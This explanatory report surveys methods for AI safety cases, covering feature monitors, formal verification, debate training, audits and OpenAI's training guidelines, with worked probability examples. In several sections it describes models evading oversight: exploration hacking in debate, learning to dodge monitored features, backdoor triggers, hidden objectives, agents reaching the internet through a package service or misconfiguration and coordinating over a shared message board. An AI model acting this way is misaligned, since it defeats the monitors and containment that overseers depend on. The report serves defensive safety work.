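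One sketch relies on the model's internal activity instead. The developers break this activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to concepts people recognise. They list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and look for the matching features. While people use the model, software monitors these features and ends the session if it detects a highly concerning one, such as a feature for the intention to carry out a harmful plan.

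Monitoring a model's internal features still requires a list, but of concepts instead of plans. A model could sabotage a company in countless ways, many of which would involve deceiving someone. If every plan that involves deception activates a feature for deception, the monitor can catch plans that nobody has imagined.

To test this, the sketch uses three "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. In the hypothetical results, features of concern activate every time one of them misbehaves. Suppose the three were a random sample of all the ways a model could turn out malicious. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the monitor could still miss up to 63% of those ways, because a monitor that catches only 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time:

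0.37³ ≈ 0.05

Developers would choose the kinds of malicious AI they consider most plausible, so their evidence would be weakest for the kinds they hadn't considered.

The sketch also depends on process evidence that the developers never used these features in training. If they had, the model might have learned to avoid activating them while still misbehaving, much as a model can learn to satisfy a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A monitor for harmful intentions also won't catch a model that causes harm by mistake.

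Clymer and colleagues describe a related argument, in which the developer shows that the system represents its actions as harmless. The argument would need fundamental advances in research. It could cover harms that no person has named, but only if the system recognises them. Deference to AI advisers has the same limitation. An adviser may think of failures that people missed, but the assurer still needs a reason to believe that it finds enough of them.

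Anthropic concluded that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. It also thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible.

### Proof against a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about mathematical guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

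A simple example is a firewall for a power grid or water system that now uses the internet instead of dedicated wires. The specification might be that no message gets through unless the sender holds a secret key. The world model would describe the firewall's hardware and what an attacker can do. A proof would then cover every possible message, including attacks nobody has invented, whereas tests can cover only a sample.

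However, the world model has to include every effect that matters to the specification, or deliberately overestimate the effects. The proof doesn't cover attacks that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about messages also wouldn't stop an employee from giving away the key.

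The specification can have gaps too. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A simpler test, such as whether the advice contradicts official guidance, could be gamed in the same way as user ratings.

World models don't always need a list of everything that could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can allow for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and that the proof must hold for every behaviour in the set. Suppose a proof for a self-driving car assumes only that pedestrians move at no more than 10 metres per second. It covers every path a person could take within that limit, but not someone riding an electric bike faster than that.

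Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, uses biology as an example. He says scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and he compares what some proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is an AI system that screens genetic sequences before a laboratory makes them. This system needs a world model of how molecular structures cause disease.

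Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, the probability that it is safe in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. RobotCorp's objective allows a 1-in-10,000 chance of unacceptable harm. Meeting it over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 10 million. The proof can't supply this number, which has to include the probability of anything the modellers left out, so the assurer still has to judge how likely an unlisted failure is.

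They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough, in which case people should be able to model it too. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that accurate enough models are impossible in principle. But the system needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model must be accurate for every plan the system might try. A system can also cause harm by accident, without predicting anything correctly.

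Their remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is the most persuasive of the three replies because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, although it is much harder to challenge the assumption that nothing outside the model matters.

Software can check some assumptions while the system runs. If a self-driving car's sensors show something that doesn't fit the world model, a simpler backup system can take over and bring the car to a safe state. This helps with surprises that nobody listed, provided the sensors detect them and the backup has time to act.

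Dalrymple set up ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, published in early 2024, was partly to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, thought it less likely that countries would agree on this in time. The programme had also dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he expected general models to provide many of the necessary abilities soon. The programme now concentrates on tools for producing and checking proofs. Their first main application is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall.

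The speaker in the FAR.AI talk supports a similar use of formal verification, though he doesn't consider verified software a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. The proof is outcome evidence because it is about the finished system, but much of the evidence that the assumptions are complete will be about who reviewed them and how.

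### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from AISI, centres its argument on the training method. Its example is an imagined AI company that uses an agent for research. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people one to two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results, in ways people can't detect because it is somewhat better at the work than they are.

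The developers train the agent through debate to make it honest. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides the result, and training rewards each system according to how well it did. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both systems.

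The first premise is that training has brought both systems close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy. A mathematical proof would show that such a pair of systems can exist with realistic computing power, and training records would show that further training brings little improvement. But a system might engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, where it avoids trying some winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about.

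Buhl and colleagues require an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the system isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Developers then wouldn't have to define every form of scheming, because they would only need to know whether the system could have earned more reward. Nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee. One idea is to keep the first system fixed and train its opponent further. If the first system's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues call their belief that exploration hacking (deliberately leaving strategies untried) is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for supporting evidence blank.

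The second premise is that systems near equilibrium give wrong answers in at most a small proportion of cases, ε′. The developers can't check this directly without knowing the right answers, so they compare the debate with an imaginary one in which the systems explore every argument and counterargument and a judge considers them all. A real debate follows only one path, but two strong debaters should choose the path that matters most, just as a single game between strong Go players is evidence of which moves were best.

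This comparison fails if a system can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope that their version of debate prevents this. Judges may also share a bias, which training would teach the systems to exploit. Developers could check the judges in mathematics, where the answers are known, but might not discover how they go wrong in other fields. Buhl and colleagues address three possible problems and then add the claim that there are no others, which developers would support with red-teaming.

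The third premise is that the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the company uses the agent. The debates continue during use, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. This works only if the company can tolerate the errors that happen before each retraining, so it would not work if one decision could cause a catastrophe. If one bad decision can cost at most $1,000 and the developers retrain after every 100 decisions, the agent can do up to $100,000 of damage before they correct it.

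The last premise is that errors at rate ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions in a single run, more than the agent could get past the debates.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad, so it averages one bad action per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and they occur independently, the chance of at least ten in one run is about 1 in 9 million. If someone has overlooked a method of sabotage that takes only three, the chance is about 8%. The bad actions also may not be independent. An agent that takes none in nine runs and ten in the next has the same average, but one run in ten contains enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the data centre to stop the agent from coordinating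 its bad actions across runs, and acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset.

The developers have to know what they are trying to prevent before they can count bad actions. The sketch lists three dangers, which are false research, malicious code and the agent's escape. It also claims that these are all the relevant failure modes. The developers would support this claim by having experts analyse possible threats.

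| Premise | Planned evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached a near-equilibrium | Mathematical proof, training records, exploration guarantee | Mostly process |
| Near equilibrium, errors are rare | Mathematical proof, trials of the judges, red-teaming of the argument | Mostly theory and process |
| Errors stay rare during use | Checks that retraining is frequent and correctly set up | Process |
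| Rare errors can't cause unacceptable outcomes | Threat analysis, calculations, checks on the data centre | Mostly outcome; process for the claim that the threats are complete |

Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first detailed AI safety case to rest mainly on theory about training instead of test results. It therefore comes closer than the other proposals here to replacing outcome evidence with process evidence. But the theory links good training to honest answers only if several unproven premises hold, and honest answers lead to safety only if the data centre limits the harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think developers could make a strong case this way with current techniques.

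### When layers fail together

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could combine several imperfect arguments, as long as they are independent. Engineers call the same approach to safeguards defence in depth. If three layers of protection each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Nobody has to list the failures in advance, because a layer may stop one that its designers never considered. But the small number depends on independence. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables all three. Each layer then fails 1% of the time from the common cause and about 9% of the time for reasons of its own, so the probability that all three fail is about

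0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

or 1.1%, roughly ten times as high. More layers hardly help, because the common cause still disables them all 1% of the time. Ten independent layers would fail together once in 10 billion cases, but ten layers with this common cause would fail together about once in 100.

The debate sketch has a similar problem. Before using a research paper, the developers have another trained copy of the model debate whether the paper is true. They repeat the debate several times and accept the paper only if it passes every time. This repetition reduces random mistakes but does little about mistakes the model makes every time or a bias all the judges share.

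Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure among seven methods of training or altering AI systems to behave well. They chose seven conditions under which the methods might fail and judged which conditions would affect each method. The table compares three of the methods: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, debate, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken concepts such as honesty.

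| Condition | Human ratings | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the method's cost | Not affected | Unclear | Not affected |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | May fail | Not affected | May fail |
| AI systems cooperate against their overseers | Not affected | May fail | Not affected |
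| Narrow training on bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
| The model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Two other inexpensive methods, training on ratings from an AI and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, may fail under the same five conditions as training on human ratings. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than one might expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only condition under which both may clearly fail. Dung and Mai note that nobody has yet shown whether debate works in practice with the most capable models, let alone in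 combination with other methods.

They judged only Scientist AI to be safe from that last condition. It is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. But they expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

Dung and Mai emphasise that these judgements are exploratory, and a shared condition doesn't establish how often two methods would fail together. They do cite some experimental evidence from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever its input contained a particular trigger. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good behaviour and training on deliberately difficult inputs could all fail to remove this tendency, even in combination.

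Dung and Mai left out safeguards such as monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for different reasons. A locked door, for example, doesn't depend on how a model generalises from its training. But even different safeguards can share a weakness if the same people maintain them or the same budget cut affects them. The developer therefore needs to know about every important common cause of failure, though it no longer needs a list of every failure. Seven well-chosen conditions are a useful start, but the calculation above shows how much a missing one could matter.

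### Limits on the damage

A developer can avoid some of these problems by limiting what the system can do to the outside world. RobotCorp could build a speed limit into a robot's hardware, which would reduce the force of any collision, whether the agent made a mistake, schemed or failed in some way that nobody has described. But a slow robot arm can still crush a hand against a wall unless something also limits how hard it pushes. The developer therefore still needs a list of the ways the robot can hurt someone, but that list is far shorter than a list of the ways its software can fail.

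How the developer defines the limit also matters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had put on its list. A machine that makes only approved sequences would block unlisted pathogens too, but it would be less useful to researchers, and someone would still have to check that the approved sequences were harmless separately and in combination.

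For an AI agent, the corresponding list contains the channels through which the agent can affect anything outside its environment. In the debate sketch, the data centre has no outside connection, so the developers should be able to list the ways anything leaves it. That is much easier than listing everything a capable agent might do inside. Such a list can still miss a channel. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents, for example, reached the internet through the package service. An engineer could have asked what else that service could carry.

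Even a complete list of channels doesn't limit the harm that permitted outputs can do. A research paper that leaves the data centre through the proper channel may persuade the company to adopt a dangerous training method, and limiting the paper's length wouldn't limit the consequences of believing it. Limits on damage are therefore most convincing when the harm depends on something physical, such as speed or the amount of a drug in a pump's reservoir, or when people can reverse whatever the system does before it causes serious harm.

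## How can assurers search for unlisted failures and state the remaining doubt?

An assurer who relies on a list, whether of failures, dangerous concepts or channels out of a data centre, needs a reason to think the list omits nothing important. To get one, she can ask people to attack the safety case, and she can measure how much they tend to miss.

### One claim, from doubt to resolution

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds a safety case in three stages. The developer first makes the positive case, in which every step follows logically and strong evidence supports the lowest claims. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the developer tries to answer them. Finally, someone records any remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

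*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published template for a cyber inability argument, which claims that a model is too weak to give attackers dangerous help. Developers can test whether a model helps with known kinds of attack, but not with kinds that nobody has invented. For those, the template relies on noticing the attack and responding quickly. In the paper's hypothetical version, the company needs at most seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the AI system offline. This total is right only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends, so the case states that assumption as a separate claim that critics can challenge.

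The claim about the last day rests on a successful test of the company's emergency protocol. A defeater can attack it at three points:

| Kind of defeater | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | In a past emergency, the company took three days to shut a system down |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test log leaves out the time that managers spent deciding |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | In a real emergency, executives would be under pressure to keep the system running, so the test was unrepresentative |

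The first two examples are invented, but Barrett and colleagues raise the third. Until someone investigates that defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, including the top-level one. If investigators find that the executives would follow the protocol anyway, they have refuted the defeater and the claim stands. If they confirm the defeater, the developer has to change the system or the argument.

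Barrett and colleagues suggest one such change, which is to have an independent authority oversee the shutdown decision. Suppose the company does this, and in an unannounced drill the authority shuts the system down within six hours. That answers the doubt about the executives but creates a new one, because the authority may be unreachable at night. A duty rota removes most of this new doubt. Someone then has to assess and accept the residual doubt, which may be the chance that everyone on the rota is ill at once.

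When a team has many open doubts, Barrett and colleagues put those that threaten the logic of the argument first, then those that would force a major redesign. The redesign doubts come early because a redesign may make smaller doubts irrelevant.

### Nine doubts out of ten

In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) treat confidence as something people gain by finding and removing reasons for doubt. They write 9|10 when nine out of ten doubts have been removed. This is a useful record of the work done, but it's easy to mistake for a 90% probability that the claim is true.

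Suppose a new reviewer thinks of ten more doubts. The score falls to 9|20, although the system hasn't changed and the developer now knows more about it. A team that stopped looking after the first ten and resolved the one still open would have a perfect score. The count also gives a gap in a test log the same weight as a doubt that could invalidate the whole case. Above all, the second number includes only the doubts people have thought of, and nobody knows how many others there are.

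Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should make an assurer more confident than she was before anyone raised it, or only restore her earlier confidence. The answer probably depends on how the doubt was found. If critics found it during a thorough search that turned up nothing else, the search is good evidence that few others remain. If they found it by chance, there may be many more like it.

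Barrett and colleagues also tried probabilities. The seven-day claim depends on seven elements: three pieces of evidence, an assumption behind each, and the assumption that there are no delays between the steps. They gave these elements illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. If the elements are independent and the claim needs all of them, its probability is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

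A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. Here they come to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the method gives no confidence at all. For 95% confidence in the claim, each element would need a probability of about 99.3%, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

By the same arithmetic, a case with 70 elements would need about 99.93% for each. A longer case therefore tends to score worse, even if the extra length comes from thoroughness. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such figures mainly to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

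A doubt that nobody has raised doesn't appear in the multiplication, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Asking more people may not help if they all know the same things. Barrett and colleagues had 50 simulated experts estimate how likely eight defeaters were to hold, but all 50 were copies of one small OpenAI model playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers repeated the exercise. This shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't establish that it is accurate, because all the copies have the same gaps in information.

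### A doubt that nobody can measure

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend having other people try to refute it. After the team challenges its own work, colleagues who weren't involved would do the same, followed by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. They also compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the opposing biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. But this doesn't correct for ignorance that both sides share, so they can still miss a failure that neither has thought of.

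Assurance 2.0 requires assurers to assess the risk from each residual doubt, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. Barrett and colleagues found that this assessment is circular for new kinds of cyberattack. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet. That leaves a doubt about whether the monitoring would detect such an attack, and nobody can estimate how likely that is without knowing what the attack looks like.

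Barrett and colleagues tentatively suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, by arguing that the organisation could withstand an attack and recover from it. For instance, offline backups let a company restore its files however an attacker destroyed them. Like a syringe pump's small reservoir, backups work without a list of causes, but only against one kind of harm, since they can't undo the theft of files. Barrett and colleagues also suggest stating a tolerable probability of harm in the top claim, which would push engineers to design the system to meet it.

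### Estimating what a search has missed

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a search has missed from what it found. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 20 of the kinds have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that the next failure has a probability of

20/200 = 10%

of being of a new kind. To see why, set aside any one of the 200 failures and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. For 20 of them, it doesn't. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, it has about the same chance of being new.

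So about 10% of further findings will be of new kinds, until the testers have found more of those kinds. If the 200 failures came from 10,000 test sessions, about one session in 500 will reveal a new kind. The testers can't work out from this estimate how many kinds are missing, because two unseen kinds that each cause 5% of failures would give the same 10% as a thousand that each cause 0.01%.

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish, estimates the total. Suppose two teams search the same system independently. One finds 40 failures and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the failures, the total is

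40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 failures, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. This estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A standard error calculation gives a plausible range of about 65 to 130 failures in total.

Shared blind spots make both estimates too low. Suppose there are another 100 failures that appear only after a day of continuous work, and neither team runs the system for more than an hour. The teams still find 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common, and estimate a total of 100. The true total is 200, so 142 remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't change either, because none of the additional failures appeared in testing.

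The teams don't have to be completely blind to a failure for this to happen. Suppose a system has 50 easy failures, each of which a team has a 60% chance of finding, and 150 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each team finds 37.5 failures and they have about 18.4 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is then

37.5² / 18.4 ≈ 76

when there are really 200. The error can also go the other way. If the teams divide the work between them, they will have few findings in common and will overestimate the total. Testers can also lower the Good–Turing estimate by accident. A red team that discovers a flaw and demonstrates it 50 times adds 50 findings without adding a kind seen only once.

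A second search is therefore most useful when it could catch what the first would miss. Suppose an assurer's first search finds nothing, and she then thinks there is a 60% chance that no serious failure remains. If none remains, a second search would find nothing 90% of the time and raise a false alarm the other 10%. If one does remain, a second search using the same methods might still find nothing 85% of the time, so another clean result would raise her confidence only to 61%. If different methods reduced that 85% to 30%, a clean result would raise her confidence to 82%.

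Neither estimate measures severity. The 42 unseen failures might all be trivial, or one of them might lead to catastrophe. The teams could count only severe failures, but they would usually find too few for a useful estimate. If one team finds three severe failures and the other finds two, with none in common, the capture–recapture formula divides by zero.

### Planting a failure for others to find

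A more direct way to measure a search is to plant a failure and see whether the searchers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, even when this made its answers worse for the user. Four teams that didn't know the objective then searched for worrying behaviour and its causes.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective. The successful methods included searching the training data and studying features inside the model. Prompting the model to speak as someone other than an assistant also revealed information that ordinary tests didn't.

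An assurer should therefore ask what access an audit team had before relying on its clean report. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. As with the three model organisms in Anthropic's sketch, three successes in three tries can't rule out a much lower true success rate. If such teams succeeded only 40% of the time, all three would still succeed about 6% of the time. The training data also contained documents about the flaws that the model learned to exploit, and there might be no such documents for a model that developed a bad objective by accident. Finding one planted objective also doesn't give a detection rate for objectives that nobody would think to plant.

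### Audit, retrain, repeat

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on the company's alignment research blog, proposes making audits part of training. The name comes from the barriers that stop a beginner's bowling ball from rolling into the gutter. The developer would:

1. Train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Audit it at several points by many methods, such as examining its internal features and trying to provoke misbehaviour.
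3. If there are signs of misalignment, look for the cause, for example in the training data or in a badly designed reward.
4. Go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
5. Release the model once the audits find no more warning signs, and return to step 3 if monitoring finds one later.

The proposal depends on two hypotheses: that the process will produce a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The second hypothesis is harder to defend if the first few attempts fail. Suppose the audits miss 5% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and each retraining is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success.

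| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Average number of attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

The audits are equally good in every row, but when aligned models are rare, most of the models that pass are misaligned ones the audits missed. If many models fail before one passes, that is a reason to distrust the pass, so an assurer should ask how many models were audited before this one.

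Anthropic recognises this as selection pressure against the audits. It thinks a developer could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if it had excellent versions of all the methods the essay lists. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, even a handful of repetitions could lead to failure. The pressure is worse if the developer removes the symptom an audit detected but not its cause. Reserving one audit for the final model would help to show whether this had happened.

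Anthropic also wants red teams who know all the audits to try to build misaligned models that pass them. If any model passes, the audits need improving. A red team's failure is only indirect evidence of safety, since there are many more possible misaligned models than any team could build.

According to the essay, the approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It is meant for models at about the level of a human expert, and Anthropic expects it to become less reliable for models that reason much better than people. It also assumes that models can't do much more reasoning than today's before they write anything down, an assumption that GPT-6 Astra's looped design may already have weakened. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But warning signs help only if people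 act on them, and OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack but didn't stop the evaluations.

### What to do with a surprise

Under Assurance 2.0, staff would have recorded the unexpected message board as a defeater, a doubt about the claim that the test environment kept the agents apart. Every claim that depended on this separation would have been unsupported until someone resolved the doubt. OpenAI could not have used such a safety case to justify restarting its evaluations on 7 July while the doubt was still open.

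Carmakers use ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Redesign or restrict the car until the risk is acceptable | Keep the car's behaviour safe |
| Unknown | Search, for example by simulation and road tests, to make this group smaller | Confirm as safe when discovered |

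An engineer who discovers an unexpected hazardous scenario would move it from the unknown group to the known one, fix the problem and look for similar scenarios. After finding the message board, OpenAI's engineers could have checked every other service that the agents shared. But nobody can measure how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. As in decision theory, one discovery doesn't guarantee that fewer surprises are left. Making a model more capable also adds new scenarios, whereas a car's abilities usually stay about the same between updates.

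Safety cases can go out of date without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the claims in a safety case to measurements the developer takes while the system is in use. If a measurement crosses a set limit, software flags the affected claims for review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that this matters for companies that build on someone else's model because the supplier may change the model without telling them.

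In the cyber example, the company could measure how long it takes to detect each new kind of attack. If it discovers an attack that began three weeks ago, the claim that it detects attacks within a day is false, and staff should start the shutdown procedure. But this measurement covers only the attacks that someone discovers. An automatic check also responds only to what people chose to measure, so staff need a way to record surprises by hand and the authority to stop work because of them.

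*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument that connects ethical claims, such as who benefits and who bears the risk, with claims about the whole system and the AI model inside it. The list of hazardous scenarios needs a separate confidence argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated it. If people later discover a scenario that was not on the list, that is evidence against the method used to build it. The assurer should then add the scenario and ask what else the same method would have missed.

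In one of their examples, a model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommended large, sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The engineers traced this hazard to the model's training, gave the model information about the previous dose and penalised abrupt changes. The figure fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the engineers would have to justify the remaining risk or reduce it further.

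Another of their examples shows how watching people work can reveal missing hazards. Hospital procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency nurses sometimes have to act before the doctor writes one. An AI system that enforced this rule could delay treatment. A team would probably miss this hazard if it read only the written procedure, but might find it by watching the nurses work.

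A surprise can also mean that the people in charge don't understand the system as well as they thought. In the RobotCorp study of August 2026, Barrett and colleagues propose testing their understanding before anyone makes a decision. The decision-maker would have to explain the safety case in their own words, predict what would happen if some evidence turned out to be weaker, and find doubts of their own. They could rely on others' expertise for some parts, but would have to say where, and why those people deserved their trust.

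The decision-maker would also keep a register of what they don't understand, and note for each item whether the decision depends on it. They may not need to know how an evaluation works, for example, if only its result matters. If the decision depends on the missing knowledge, they must learn more, give good reasons for relying on someone else, or decline to decide. Barrett and colleagues similarly treat a lasting sense of unease as a reason to look for facts the case has smoothed over, and as a defeater if investigation doesn't remove it.

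Assurers can also search for unlisted failures by comparing the safety case with work in other fields. When the team compared RobotCorp's case with guidance on the risk from disloyal employees, it found harms that the case had left out, such as the fictional coding agent influencing employees or helping an outside attacker gain access to the company's data. The comparison took little effort and revealed these gaps before the agent had done anything wrong.

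Barrett and colleagues call a surprise that doesn't fit the existing argument a "rupture" and advise people to re-examine their assumptions instead of forcing the new fact into the old case. If OpenAI's staff had treated the message board as a rupture, they would have asked whether it still made sense to analyse 1,200 agents as if each worked alone.

A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks. Writing the statements made them admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case themselves. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether a person who passes would respond better to a real surprise.

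## What do developers and regulators certify now?

In late 2026, OpenAI began using safety cases for its most capable models. By then, lawmakers in Europe and California already expected developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks. Outsiders can check little beyond process evidence, such as published policies and approval records. Developers run most of the tests themselves and decide how much of the results to share.

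### A safety case before training starts

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that a developer would submit a structured safety argument before starting a reinforcement learning run. The guidelines don't cover later use of the model by employees or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

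A developer who writes a safety case before a training run can't test the model it covers, because training will change the model. The developer can test earlier versions and the sandbox that will contain the model. The rest of the argument has to be based on how the developer plans to run the training.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Review of training datasets by AI agents and by people | Process |
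| Dissents, gathered in "pre-mortems" where staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and look for the reasons | Process |
| Approval by several senior managers, each with a veto | Process |
| Audits, and rules for escalating incidents according to severity | Process |
| Hiding the model's written reasoning from automated graders | Process |
| Storing transcripts of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them | Process for the storage, outcome for the transcripts |
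| Alignment tests, including worst-case stress tests | Outcome |
| Measuring how often the model recognises a test, with limits that block the run | Outcome |
| Attacking the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model | Outcome, about the sandbox |
| Live monitoring, with alerts that can pause a run | Process until someone measures what the monitor catches |

Some of the process requirements make the outcome evidence more trustworthy. Hiding the model's reasoning from graders keeps that reasoning useful to monitors, and transcripts that cannot be altered give investigators a reliable record after an incident. Habli and Kelly recommended using process requirements this way for conventional software.

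As a further check, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run. But all three read the same safety case, so they may well all miss a failure that it leaves out. According to IT之家, the managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, and perhaps also to make it look good.

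OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### Mowshowitz's worry about lists

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, thinks developers who fully followed the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

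One of his doubts is about an item on the completeness of residual risks: "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern." He doesn't elaborate, but managers could approve a list that looks complete while omitting the most important risk.

OpenAI's containment measures depend on a shorter list, the ways a model could get out of the sandbox, but that list can also be incomplete. Nine days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had missed that route when it cut off the model's internet access.

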